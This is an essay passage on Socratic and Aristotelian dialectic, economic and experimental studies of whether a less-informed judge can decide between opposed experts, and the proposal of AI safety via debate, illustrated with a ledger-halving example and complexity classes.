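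This criterion lets a listener assess the argument without guessing at anyone's motive. But Aristotle does not call every bad argument eristic. In chapter 11, he says that a geometer who reasons from the principles of geometry and draws a faulty figure has made a mistake in geometry. He distinguishes this from eristic, which he compares to foul play in an athletic contest. As *Dialectic And Eristic* notes, Aristotle does use motive in the same chapter to distinguish eristic arguers from sophists. He says that both use the same arguments, the former to win and the latter to gain a reputation that will bring in money.

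Socrates does not always do well by this standard. In the *Gorgias* he wants to convince Polus that doing injustice is worse for a person than suffering it. He argues as follows:

1. People call things fine because they are pleasant or beneficial, and shameful because they are painful or harmful.
2. Doing injustice is more shameful than suffering it.
3. So doing injustice must be either more painful or more harmful.
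4. It is not more painful, since wrongdoers do not suffer more pain than their victims.
5. So it is more harmful.

The problem is that the first and fourth steps consider different people. Socrates illustrates the first with beautiful bodies, which please the people who look at them. In the fourth, he asks only whether injustice hurts the people who commit it. Injustice may well pain those who see or hear about it instead, and then the argument gives no reason to think that it harms the wrongdoer. Gregory Vlastos, one of the most influential modern scholars of Socrates, made this objection in 1967.

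Callicles attacks the second step, saying that doing injustice is more shameful than suffering it only by convention, that suffering it is more shameful by nature, and that Socrates exploits the ambiguity on purpose. Blyth lists this argument among several in the *Gorgias* and the *Protagoras* that a reader might suspect of being deliberately flawed. Socrates may have thought the conclusion would do Polus good, or Plato may have wanted his readers to find the mistake, but neither explanation makes the argument sound.

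Aristotle was fairly hopeful that an onlooker could notice much of this. In chapter 11 he says that people without expert knowledge can examine someone who claims to have it, because some principles are common to all subjects. The friend did this when she caught the surgeon saying both that the tear was urgent and that it could wait. But she could not have caught a false statement about a trial she had never read, and many of the premises experts disagree about are of that kind.

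### Can a contradiction prove a thesis false?

Even a faultless elenchus does not show which of the conflicting claims is false. Protagoras, for example, could have resolved the contradiction about folly by giving up any of three claims. Yet at the end of his exchange with Polus, Socrates asks whether he has not proved that what he said was true. In *The Socratic Elenchus* (1983), Vlastos asked how Socrates can claim to have proved a thesis false when he has shown only that it conflicts with premises he gave no argument for. Vlastos called this the problem of the elenchus.

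*Socratic Philosophizing* (2020) sets out his solution and the replies to it. Vlastos thought that Socrates relied on two assumptions:

- (A) Anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation.
- (B) Socrates' own moral beliefs are consistent.

If Socrates had a false moral belief, then by (A) he would also have true beliefs that contradicted it, and his beliefs would be inconsistent. But by (B) they are consistent. Vlastos therefore concluded that all of Socrates' moral beliefs are true. Since Socrates accepts the premises he uses against other people, those premises are true, and any thesis that conflicts with them must be false. If an answerer tried to save his thesis by withdrawing a premise, Socrates could find other beliefs the answerer held that contradicted the thesis.

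According to Vlastos, Socrates believed (A) because everyone he had questioned had turned out to hold beliefs that conflicted with their false ones. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith replied that no number of past refutations could show that people always have true beliefs that conflict with their false ones, because an elenchus reveals that some beliefs conflict but not which of them are true.

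They also found a gap in the proof. Assumption (A) does not say that the true beliefs must be moral. Socrates might hold a false moral belief that conflicted only with a belief about another subject, such as medicine. His moral beliefs would then be consistent with each other, as (B) requires, even though one of them was false.

Richard Kraut thought there was no problem to solve. Every argument starts from some premises that it does not support, and we don't usually conclude from this that it proves nothing. Socrates can consider his conclusion proved because he finds his premises compelling, and he can defend them if someone gives him a good reason to doubt them. Vlastos then conceded that the *Gorgias* is the only dialogue that contains evidence for (A), and that elsewhere Socrates picks premises so reasonable that he sees little risk of anyone giving them up.

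Benson denies that Socrates ever proves a thesis false. He argues that Socrates requires only that the answerer knowingly believe each premise, and requires the same of the thesis. Socrates therefore has no reason to regard the premises as better supported than the thesis, and can conclude only that the premises and the thesis are not all true. He can still infer from the contradiction that the answerer lacks the knowledge he claimed, because Socrates thinks that a person who knows a subject has consistent beliefs about it.

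Benson's reading fits the argument about folly very well. It fits the *Gorgias* less well, because Socrates speaks of proof there, though that does not mean he had one. Kraut is right that an argument can prove something from unargued premises if they are true and deserve more confidence than the thesis, but the elenchus does not itself show that its premises meet these conditions.

The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out in *Plato's Philosopher*, published in the London Review of Books, that making our beliefs consistent may reduce our knowledge as easily as increase it, because some of our beliefs are almost certainly false and we don't know which. Someone who finds that a true belief conflicts with a false one can restore consistency by dropping the true one. A judge who sees a speaker contradict himself may likewise reject the true statement.

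### The attitude to refutation

Socrates told Gorgias that he would be as glad to lose an argument as to win it. This willingness to lose looks like the most promising criterion so far, since it concerns motive but shows in behaviour. Only a speaker who wants the truth, rather than just to win, has a reason to give way when refuted.

Declarations of this kind are easy to make, however. By Benson's count, Socrates examines the supposed wisdom of twenty-one people in Plato's Socratic dialogues, and in twelve cases he says outright that he wants to learn from them. He never finds the wisdom he is looking for in any of them. To test his attitude, we would have to see him lose, but he rarely loses because he usually asks the questions.

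This nearly happens in the *Protagoras*. Socrates argues that courage is wisdom, and part of his argument is that people who know how to dive or ride are more confident than those who don't. Protagoras protests that he agreed only that courageous people are confident, and that Socrates never asked him whether confident people are courageous. Scholars disagree about whether Socrates really made that mistake. But he starts a new line of questions, asking whether some people live well and others badly, without defending the argument or admitting a fault in it.

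Conceding a point is not always a virtue, either. The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer wrote in 1831 that people defend what they have said even when they begin to doubt it, mainly because of the baseness of human nature. But he also noticed that they may have a better reason, since a good answer to an objection that looks decisive may occur to them later in the dispute. *Dialectic And Eristic* gives the example of old criminal cases that courts reopened because a convicted person's defenders refused to accept strong evidence of guilt and eventually found evidence to the contrary.

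The patient could see whether a specialist conceded an objection. She could tell whether he should have conceded only if she already knew whether the objection was sound, which is what she hoped to learn from his reaction. The criterion helps her most in easy cases, such as when a specialist repeats a claim after admitting that it was wrong.

The distinction therefore holds up, but it doesn't give listeners a test they can apply. The brothers in Plato's *Euthydemus* are plainly doing something different from Plato's Socrates at his best. But no single criterion classifies every argument correctly, and the criteria that come closest depend on facts about the speaker or the subject that a listener may not have.

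### Argument as a common task

In the eighth book of the *Topics*, his handbook of dialectic, Aristotle asks what two people owe each other when they argue. He says earlier writers left no rules for people who argue for practice or inquiry rather than to compete. He compares such people to partners in a shared task, and says that anyone who obstructs the task is a bad partner. Competitors are an exception because only one of them can win, so they have no common goal.

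Some of his rules concern conduct that anyone can observe. The answerer may say that he does not understand a question or point out that a word has several meanings. But if he accepts all of the questioner's many examples of a general claim and then rejects the claim itself, he must offer a counterexample or an argument against it. If he has neither, he is being obstructive, and a listener can notice this without knowing whether the claim is true.

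Aristotle also relaxes the demand for sincerity. The answerer may defend someone else's opinion, such as the claim of the earlier philosopher Heraclitus that good and bad are the same, and should then answer as Heraclitus would. A refutation then no longer teaches the answerer about his own beliefs, which was one of Socrates' aims, but two people can test a view that neither of them holds. Aristotle also judges the argument separately from the person who conducts it, because a skilful questioner may have a poor case to argue.

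From the thirteenth century, masters at the universities of Paris and Oxford held formal arguments of this kind, called disputations, on set questions. Opponents put forward arguments, and a respondent, often an advanced student, replied to them. The respondent did not have to believe the position he defended, just as an AI debater does not have to believe the answer an experimenter assigns it. Afterwards, often on another day, the master gave his "determination", in which he stated his own answer, argued for it, and replied to the arguments on the other side.

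Logicians also practised a stricter exercise called *obligatio*. The opponent proposed a statement, usually a false one, and a respondent who accepted it had to treat it as true for the rest of the exercise. In the version Walter Burley described at the start of the fourteenth century, the respondent had to grant whatever followed from this statement and his earlier answers, and deny whatever was inconsistent with them. He answered everything else according to what he knew, and he lost if he contradicted himself.

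Suppose the respondent is sitting in his chair and has accepted "Every man is running". If the opponent next proposes "You are a man", he grants it, because it is true and nothing he has accepted so far settles it. He must then grant "You are running". But if the opponent proposes "You are running" first, he denies it, because it is false and does not yet follow. When the opponent then proposes "You are a man", he must deny that too. Both sets of answers are consistent, and they differ only because the opponent proposed the statements in a different order, so a respondent can play perfectly and still end up denying something true.

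The exercise therefore tests skill at staying consistent, and nobody thought its outcome showed who was really running. In the disputed question, the respondent's success did not settle the question either, because the master still had to give his determination. This removes some of the temptation to win by any means, though a student might still want to impress. But the arrangement works only if the master can answer the question better than the speakers can. The patient with the bad knee has no such master, and neither does anyone supervising a system that knows more than they do.

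### Is argument adversarial by nature?

Modern philosophers have asked whether people need opponents to argue. In *A Paradigm of Philosophy: The Adversary Method* (1983), Janice Moulton criticised her colleagues for assuming that the best way to evaluate a claim is to expose it to the strongest possible opposition. She thought this assumption encouraged them to mistake aggression for competence. She also thought it narrowed what they discussed, because a critic can refute single arguments with counterexamples without considering the system of ideas they come from. The method is also less useful when people reason to work something out for themselves, or with others who already share their outlook. Moulton denied that the method came from Socrates, because she took his elenchus to be a way of shaking people's confidence so that they could begin to inquire.

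Some evidence suggests that people experience arguing as a fight. *Dialectic And Eristic* reports a 2010 study of about two hundred American students by Dale Hample and colleagues, who concluded that arguing is at its core verbal force aimed at defeating the other person. Even arguing for fun seemed to them more like boxing than gardening together. But a study of how one group of students thinks about arguing can't show that argument has to be like this.

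In *The Philosophy of Argument* (1999), Trudy Govier defended a small part of the adversarial view. If I argue that a claim is true, I imply that people who deny it are mistaken, and in that sense they are my opponents. Govier called this minimal adversariality and thought it unavoidable. People can argue without rudeness, hostility and contempt, which she called ancillary adversariality.

Phyllis Rooney (2010) objected to the first part. I may think you are mistaken without opposing you, just as a doctor who corrects a colleague's diagnosis need not become her adversary. This seems right about the word "opponent", but Govier's underlying point still holds. The two doctors disagree, and at least one of them must change her mind for them to agree. Whether that makes them adversaries depends on whether either would lose anything by changing her mind.

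Catarina Dutilh Novaes, in *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2020), describes how people can oppose each other and cooperate in the same conversation. She models a mathematical proof as an exchange between a Prover and a Skeptic. The Prover asks the Skeptic to grant some premises, then tries to lead her step by step to the conclusion. The Skeptic asks why a step follows when it is unclear, and looks for a case where the premises are true but the conclusion is false. She resists at every move, but both of them benefit if the resulting proof can withstand objections. This works because the Skeptic gains nothing by blocking a good proof. If she were rewarded whenever the Prover failed, she would have a reason to raise objections she knew were bad.

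## Can a judge who knows less than the speakers decide between them?

When speakers gain by beating each other, somebody else has to decide which of their objections are good. The medieval master could do this because he knew more than his students. Plato gave several reasons to doubt that people who know less than the speakers could do it.

### Umpires, crowds and a jury of children

In the *Protagoras*, Hippias suggests an umpire to settle the quarrel over long speeches, and Socrates objects to every possible candidate. He says it would be wrong for an inferior to oversee his betters, and an equal would add nothing because he would do much as they do. A superior would have to be wiser than Protagoras, and Socrates says no such person exists.

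Hippias' umpire would only have watched the length of the speeches, though, and that takes little wisdom. Socrates has just said he could never keep pace with the champion runner Criso, but he could presumably see whether Criso had crossed the finishing line. Socrates himself proposes that everyone present supervise together, and most of them must know less than Protagoras. But they will only plead with a speaker who refuses to answer, not decide who is right. His objection to an inferior umpire is much stronger when the umpire has to decide who is right.

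Prodicus advises the listeners to hear both speakers but to pay more attention to the wiser one. This is good advice for people who already know which speaker is wiser, but the patient with the painful knee doesn't know that.

In Plato's *Gorgias*, the orator Gorgias says he has often visited patients with his brother, a doctor, and persuaded them to accept medicine or surgery when the doctor could not. In these cases he was helping someone who knew medicine. But Gorgias also claims that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for the post of city physician, the orator would win. Socrates gets him to admit that this would happen only if the audience were ignorant of medicine. Among such people, someone who doesn't know medicine is more convincing than someone who does, because the orator needs only "some device of persuasion" that makes him seem to know.

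Socrates also says that an orator could not teach a large crowd about such important matters in a short time, so a court or assembly comes away with beliefs but without knowledge. This would limit an honest speaker too. A doctor who addressed the assembly would have to win its trust without first teaching it medicine.

Judges may also want the wrong thing. Socrates says that if boys, or men as foolish as boys, had to decide whether a cook or a doctor understood healthy food, the doctor would starve to death. Near the end of the dialogue, he imagines the cook prosecuting the doctor before a jury of children. The cook says the doctor has cut and burned the children, starved them and made them drink bitter medicines, while he himself has given them plenty of nice things. If the doctor replied that he did it all for their health, they would shout him down. Socrates expects to fare no better in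 an Athenian court, and Plato wrote this after Athenian jurors had condemned Socrates to death.

The cook hardly needs to lie, because the doctor did cut the children and make them fast. The cook only leaves out why. A penalty for false statements would therefore not protect the doctor. Somebody has to tell the children the reason, and they have to understand it and care about it.

In the first book of the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates suggest a way to avoid needing a judge. Thrasymachus has argued in a long speech that an unjust life is better than a just one. Socrates tells Plato's brother Glaucon that they could answer with a speech about the advantages of justice, and Thrasymachus could then reply, but they would need judges to count and measure the advantages each side had listed. If they instead agree on each step as they go, they will be "both judges and pleaders" themselves. Glaucon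 prefers the second method.

But the method works only while the speakers really agree. Later in the same conversation, Thrasymachus complains that Socrates won't let him make a speech, and offers to nod along as people do when old women tell stories. Socrates asks him not to answer against his own belief. Thrasymachus says he will do so anyway, to please Socrates. Socrates carries on and reaches his conclusion, but one of the two judges has not accepted it. The method would spare the patient from judging only if her specialists came to agree, and even then they might agree on the wrong treatment.

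### The case for opposed speakers

John Stuart Mill defended public disagreement in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He thought very few people can judge a question fairly when only one side has an advocate, so the truth has a chance only if every side finds advocates who can get a hearing. Mill admitted that open argument often makes partisans more stubborn, but he expected it to benefit the calmer bystander who listens. He also thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, because believers defend them in earnest and as well as they can.

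Economists have studied speakers who argue for whichever decision benefits them, whatever they believe. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between such speakers brings out everything a decision-maker needs to know. They assumed that speakers can withhold information, but that the decision-maker can verify anything they reveal.

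Suppose five trials have tested the operation the surgeon recommends, and both specialists know all the results. The results score +3, +2, −1, −2 and −4, with positive scores favoring the operation. The total is −2, so the patient should refuse the operation. She doesn't know how many trials there are. She adds up whatever results she sees, never wonders what is missing, and has the operation if her total is above zero. The surgeon wants her total as high as possible, and the second specialist wants it as low as possible.

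| Who speaks | Results she sees | Her total | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon alone | +3, +2 | +5 | Operate |
| The second specialist alone | −1, −2, −4 | −7 | Don't operate |
| Both | +3, +2, −1, −2, −4 | −2 | Don't operate |

Hearing only the second specialist happens to lead her to the right decision. But if the best trial had scored +10 instead of +3, the true total would be +5, and he would still have shown her only the three bad results. When both speak, she reaches the correct total in either case, because each result helps one of the specialists, who therefore shows it to her. She doesn't need to know any medicine beyond how to read a result, or which specialist is more honest.

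A more suspicious patient might decide correctly after hearing only the surgeon. Suppose she knows that there are five trials, that none can score below −4, and that the surgeon wants to operate. When he shows her only +3 and +2, she assumes that each missing result is −4, which gives a total of −7. He then does better to show her the −1 and the −2 as well, since she is treating both as worse than they are. She correctly takes the one remaining result to be −4. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is this sophisticated and well informed. But real people often draw weaker conclusions from silence, and many restaurants don't display their hygiene grade when doing so is optional.

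Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates for himself. Shin found that hearing the parties is better even if investigating would make the arbitrator, on average, as well informed as they are. One reason is that he can learn from a party's silence. When a party would probably have evidence if its claim were true, he can require that party to prove the claim and count a failure to do so against it. To do this, the arbitrator again needs to know something about the parties.

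### When competition fails

The naive patient reaches the truth only because the specialists want opposite things. Suppose she instead consults two surgeons who compete for her business. Each wants to perform the operation himself, and neither wants her to refuse it. Both show her the +3 and +2 trials and leave out the other three, so she gets the wrong answer even though they are rivals. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough to lead an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker to the right answer, though it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

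The speakers must also know the facts that need to be disclosed. If the second specialist had never heard of the trial that scored −4, the patient would see +3, +2, −1 and −2. Her total would be +2, and she would have the operation.

The debate in this example doesn't help the patient at all if she can't check anything. Suppose the specialists only describe the results, and she can't read the reports. The surgeon says that they add up to +10, and his colleague says −10. They would say the same if the true total were +2 instead of −2. She hears the same conversation in both cases, so it can't help her tell which total is true. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because the speaker can make a false one as easily as a true one.

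Even checkable evidence can mislead when nobody has time to go through it all. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, modelled both a court that compares only each party's most favourable piece of evidence and a neutral investigator who averages a sample. Suppose the five trials had scored +4, −2, −2, −2 and −2. The surgeon's best result is +4 and his colleague's is −2, so the court would favour the operation, although the average of all five is −0.8. In this model, however, the parties usually know more than the investigator, and neither arrangement is always better.

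The specialists may also agree on the results and disagree about what they mean. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) modelled a court that chooses between interpretations of the evidence, each constructed by one of the parties. An interpretation further from the most likely one is less likely to win, but its party gains more if it does. If the court can't tell perfectly which interpretation fits the evidence better, its decisions are biased in favour of the party with the less likely and more extreme one. The patient is in a similar position when the surgeon says that a trial is decisive and his colleague says that it is worthless.

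Adding speakers does not always help either. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) considers parties who must pay to disclose what they know. Under some conditions, each party discloses less when it expects the others to disclose more, so an additional party can leave the judge worse off. If the parties must instead pay to hide or falsify information, more disclosure by one can lead the others to disclose more.

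### Who looks for the evidence?

The specialists discussed so far knew the evidence from the start, but usually somebody has to find it. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explained why two partisans may search more thoroughly than a neutral investigator.

Suppose a hospital committee is deciding whether to perform more knee operations, perform fewer, or carry on as before. People can search for evidence in favour of more operations and for evidence in favour of fewer. Each search costs £1,000 and succeeds 40% of the time. If only one search succeeds, the committee changes its policy in that direction. If both fail, it carries on as before. It also does so if both succeed, because the findings cancel out. The committee can't measure how hard anyone has searched, so it can reward people only according to its final decision.

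If the committee employs one investigator, it has to pay him only when it changes its policy, since he could otherwise earn his money by doing nothing. If he makes one search, he has a 40% chance of being paid. If he makes both, there is a 48% chance that exactly one succeeds. He earns nothing when both succeed, so the second search costs him £1,000 and raises his chance of payment by only 8 percentage points. The committee would have to offer him £12,500 to make it worthwhile.

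Suppose the committee instead employs two advocates, and pays each one only if it changes its policy in the direction he argues for. An advocate who doesn't search is never paid. One who does is paid when his search succeeds and his rival's fails, which happens 24% of the time, so a reward of about £4,170 is enough to make him search. On average, the committee pays the two advocates £2,000 in total, while it would pay the single investigator £6,000 for the same two searches. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no reward of this kind would persuade the investigator to make both.

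The advocates cost less because neither of them has to look for evidence that would cancel out his own. But the comparison depends on how the committee pays. If it could pay the investigator for each piece of evidence he found, he would have a good reason to search on both sides. A conscientious investigator might do so even without that pay.

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested whether partisans search harder. They asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a criminal case. Adams had stabbed his friend Zemp with a piece of glass after Zemp knocked him to the floor of a tavern, and the court had to decide whether Adams had used more force than he needed to defend himself. The students bought facts about the case with points they were trying to save, then chose which facts to pass on.

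The experimenters told half the students to advance one party's interests and the others to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The first group believed they would earn more if their party won. The experimenters also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found favoured his side.

The partisans bought significantly more facts than the students helping the court only when most of what they found was unfavourable. When three-quarters of the facts were against them, the partisans bought about 26 on average, and the students helping the court bought about 20. When half or more of the facts were favourable, the two groups did not differ significantly. This is a narrower benefit than advocates of the adversarial system usually claim.

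The facts they passed on were much more one-sided. The partisans gave the court almost nothing that hurt their own side, while the others passed on favourable and unfavourable facts in nearly the proportions they had found. A judge who hears one partisan therefore needs to hear the opposing partisan too.

A judge who hears both partisans may still get a distorted picture. Students with mostly unfavourable facts bought an average of 27.5 facts when they faced another partisan, while students with mostly favourable facts bought 17. If each student had passed on only the helpful facts, the judge would have heard about seven facts for the weaker side and thirteen for the stronger, raising the weaker side's share from a quarter of the facts to about a third. The judge could correct for this only if she knew how hard each student had searched.

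### What happened when people had to judge

In 2000, Michael Block and colleagues published an experiment testing whether opponents or a questioning judge are better at uncovering a hidden fact. One participant, "Mr. Wrong", should have lost the dispute and knew the hidden fact, which would discredit him. Under the adversarial procedure, the two parties controlled what the referee heard, and the referee listened passively before deciding. Under the inquisitorial procedure, the referee controlled the inquiry and treated the parties as witnesses.

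When only Mr. Wrong knew the discrediting fact, the inquisitorial procedure revealed more and led to more accurate decisions, but the adversarial procedure did better when his opponent, "Mr. Right", had some idea what the fact was. It seems that an opponent helps a judge most when the opponent has some idea where to look. In the patient's case, the second specialist is useful because he knows the trials that the surgeon would rather not mention.

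In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) used part of the same data to see what referees decided when the decisive fact never came out. The inquisitorial referees were more accurate, although under Shin's model the adversarial procedure should have been more accurate in such cases if one party was better informed than the other. The adversarial referees tended to divide the disputed amount equally more often. That may be a sensible compromise over money, but it doesn't help a patient who must either have an operation or not.

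Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, put their judges in a position even more like hers. They recruited 324 adults from undergraduate classes and gave them two-choice mathematics problems from the SAT, an American university admissions test. Participants had 60 seconds per problem, and they earned 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. A control group worked alone.

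In the other groups, the experimenters chose two participants before each problem and showed them the right answer. One of these "experts" earned money for every person who then answered correctly, and the other for every person who answered wrongly. Both could lie, and everyone knew that one was hostile, but the judges didn't know which. In theory, they should have ignored both experts.

In some groups, the experts could also give reasons and reply to each other up to three times. In others, they paid a fine for lying, or the experimenters checked their statements and replaced false ones with the right answer. The table shows, in percentage points, how the experts' honesty differed from that of experts who only competed, and how the judges' accuracy differed from that of the control group.

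| What the experimenters added to the competition | Change in how often experts told the truth | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | +14 |
| An exchange of reasons, free of charge | no clear change | +44 |
| A $1 fine for every lie | +41 | +51 |
| A $15 fine for every lie | +44 | +56 |
| A 50% chance of a check | no clear change | +23 |
| A 50% chance of a check, with a $1 fine | +41 | +46 |
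| A certain check | no clear change | +54 |

The 14-point gain from competition alone may be due to chance. Boudreau and McCubbins found that it came from the cases in which both experts told the truth. The judges seem to have assumed that two experts who agreed must be right. This worked because both experts lied about the same problem only twice, but it doesn't help a judge who hears two different answers.

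The most informative result for debate comes from letting the experts give reasons. When they did, the friendly expert always told the truth and the hostile one always lied, so the judges heard a contradiction every time. They still did far better than people who worked alone, and not much worse than judges who received only statements the experimenters had verified as true. Hearing the reasons also raised the judges' average earnings by about 13 cents a problem, so they were not just guessing where they would otherwise have left a blank.

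Boudreau and McCubbins had predicted that reasons would not help unless they were clear enough for people to check the answer themselves. That exception probably explains much of the result. The judges' SAT mathematics scores ranged from 450 to a perfect 800, so many of them could presumably recognise a correct solution even if they could not find it in a minute.

The fines and checks are less useful to the patient than they look. The experimenters could punish a lie because they knew the answer, and if the patient knew someone who had the answer, she could ask that person instead. Fines might still help where somebody can find out the truth later, or check a few statements out of many. In the experiment, a $1 fine worked nearly as well as a $15 one, although a hostile expert could typically earn up to $5.50 by misleading everyone.

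In 2014 Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier published four experiments that separate the effect of good arguments from that of confidence. In a rough version of one of their problems, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried person. The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her, and he is married. Most people reply that they can't tell without knowing whether Linda is married.

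Participants who had given a wrong answer often changed their minds when they read an argument for the right one, and hardly anyone switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Among those who had been wrong, the most confident were as likely to change their minds as the least confident. When people solved problems in groups, a member who had the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even if someone else was more confident. One of the experiments found similar results with ten-year-olds, so children can sometimes recognise the better argument too.

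But this happened with problems whose solutions are easy to follow once somebody explains them. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports a less encouraging result. People who repeatedly shared and updated their opinions about questions of fact often gave wrong answers confidently, and influence from others made this worse. Group interaction and individual confidence accounted for more of the error than lack of competence did. People who learn only what others think may have little to go on except how many agree and how sure they seem, whereas people who hear an argument about Linda can test it.

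### How much of Plato's case survives

Socrates was wrong if he meant that an inferior can never judge between his betters. The patient in the example knows less than either specialist and isn't even suspicious, but she reaches the right decision because their interests are opposed and she can check what they show her. The experiment with SAT problems suggests that real people can sometimes do this too, even when one expert lies to them every time.

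The models also provide a partial reply to the cook. He misleads the children by leaving out information, which an opponent can supply. If the doctor could point to children who took the bitter medicine and recovered, and to others who refused it and died, he would have a better defence than the one Socrates gives him. Socrates has him say only that he acted for the children's health, which is cheap talk that a sensible jury would have no reason to believe.

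But the doctor's evidence would help only if the jury could understand it. In the disclosure example, the patient can read a trial's result, and the hard work of deciding how much it should count is already done. Socrates' assembly could not have judged a medical argument even if both speakers had shown it every relevant fact. Gorgias' orator could then misinterpret genuine documents instead of forging them, and Froeb and colleagues expect biased decisions in that case.

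The models also leave out the children's love of sweets. Milgrom and Roberts' decision-maker wants to decide correctly and lacks only information, and Boudreau and McCubbins paid their judges for right answers. Plato's jury would rather have the cook's food than good health. An opponent can correct a judge's false belief about what is healthy, but that doesn't help if she doesn't care about her health. In an experiment published in 1972, Lind and colleagues found that a judge's initial bias affected the decision less when two people presented the facts than when one did. But that bias was about what the judge expected to be true, and people may find it easier to give up an expectation than something they enjoy.

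Socrates' complaint about time is harder to assess. He is right that nobody can teach a crowd medicine in an afternoon, but the crowd may not need to learn it. People who could not solve the problem about Linda could follow the solution in a few seconds, because it has only two cases, both obvious. A dispute about a knee operation may involve hundreds of steps, many of them obvious only to a doctor. A weak judge could still decide it if the speakers could narrow their disagreement to one step she was able to check, and the theory of AI debate depends on whether they can.

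## Why should a debate between two AI systems favour the true answer?

A weak judge can decide a dispute that involves hundreds of steps if the speakers lead her to one step that settles it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game that rewards two AI systems for leading the judge to such a step.

Both systems see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, and may be told to choose whoever said "the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum (a win scores 1, say, and a loss −1), so neither system can gain by helping the other. The systems choose their own answers, and may choose the same one, so the rules don't force either to defend a falsehood.

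Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge could have chosen wrongly after any of the earlier statements, so the debate should continue until one speaker has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

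Alice and Bob never list everything that matters, such as beaches and summer temperatures, but follow one of many possible lines of argument. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching two professionals play the board game Go. An amateur can't tell which moves were mistakes, but she can count the score at the end. The winner is probably the better player, though one game is good evidence only if both players are strong.

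The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", meaning that it is hard to tell a lie that survives an opponent who is looking for the flaw. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

If debate favours the true answer, training on the judge's verdicts should make the systems more honest. They would learn by self-play, in which a system practises against a copy of itself. At first both copies argue badly, and a slightly better argument wins. As one copy improves, the other has to improve as well. Programs have already learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level this way. Once a system is trained, developers could use its opening answer without holding a debate.

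### Finding one false entry in a ledger

A charity has made 1,024 payments totalling £61,440. Alice claims the total is £61,952, which is £512 too much, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge can add two numbers and look up one payment, but she has no time to add up the whole ledger.

Alice must split her total into a subtotal for payments 1 to 512 and another for payments 513 to 1,024. The judge checks that they add up to £61,952, and Alice loses at once if they don't. But the true subtotals add up to £61,440, so at least one of Alice's must be false. Bob names a false one, and Alice has to split it the same way.

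| Step | Payments in dispute | Alice's figure | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1–1,024 | £61,952 | £61,440 |
| 1 | 513–1,024 | £30,822 | £30,310 |
| 2 | 513–768 | £15,932 | £15,420 |
| 3 | 641–768 | £8,102 | £7,590 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 9 | 699–700 | £630 | £118 |
| 10 | 700 | £557 | £45 |

Each step halves the number of payments in dispute, so after ten steps only one is left. Alice now has to claim that payment 700 was £557. The judge looks it up, finds £45, and decides for Bob, having done ten additions and read one entry.

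Alice can't escape by dividing the error differently. If she puts £256 of it into each half, Bob can challenge either half. If she goes on dividing it evenly, each payment ends up only 50p too high, but the judge can still see that £45.50 is not £45. (A judge who could see only roughly how large a payment was would miss this, so the method is less reliable when the evidence is vague.)

Now suppose Alice gives the true total and Bob falsely denies it. She gives true subtotals at every step. Whichever half Bob challenges, the dispute ends at a payment that matches her figure, and she wins. So with best play, the honest speaker wins whether making the claim or challenging it.

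Bob needs to know much more than the judge, because he must know the true subtotals to pick the false half each time. If he picked at random, and Alice had put the whole error into one payment, he would reach that payment only once in 1,024 debates on average.

Irving and colleagues use the same halving argument to count the prime numbers below a very large limit. At the end, the judge only checks whether a single number is prime. The number of steps grows very slowly with the limit, and about a trillion numbers would take only forty steps.

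### How much a weak judge can decide

To find out which other questions debate could settle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists use this limit as a rough test of whether a calculation is practical.

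The problems that such a program can solve on its own form a class called P. If an adviser proposes a solution for it to check, the program can also handle the problems in a class called NP. For example, suppose a school wants to fit 100 exams into ten sessions so that no pupil has two at once. There are 10<sup>100</sup> ways to assign the exams to sessions, far too many to try. But if the adviser produces a timetable that works, the judge can quickly confirm that it does.

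An opponent makes further questions possible. Suppose the school wants the cheapest timetable that works. Alice proposes one, and she is right if Bob can't produce a cheaper one. The judge only has to compare two timetables. In symbols, Alice can win if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

This means that there is some statement x by Alice such that, for every reply y by Bob, the judge H decides question q in her favour. A longer debate adds more turns:

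∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a debate with optimal play can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limited number of moves. The debaters can settle this by playing the game, and the judge needs to know only the rules and how to count the score. PSPACE includes all of NP, and computer scientists believe it also contains much harder problems.

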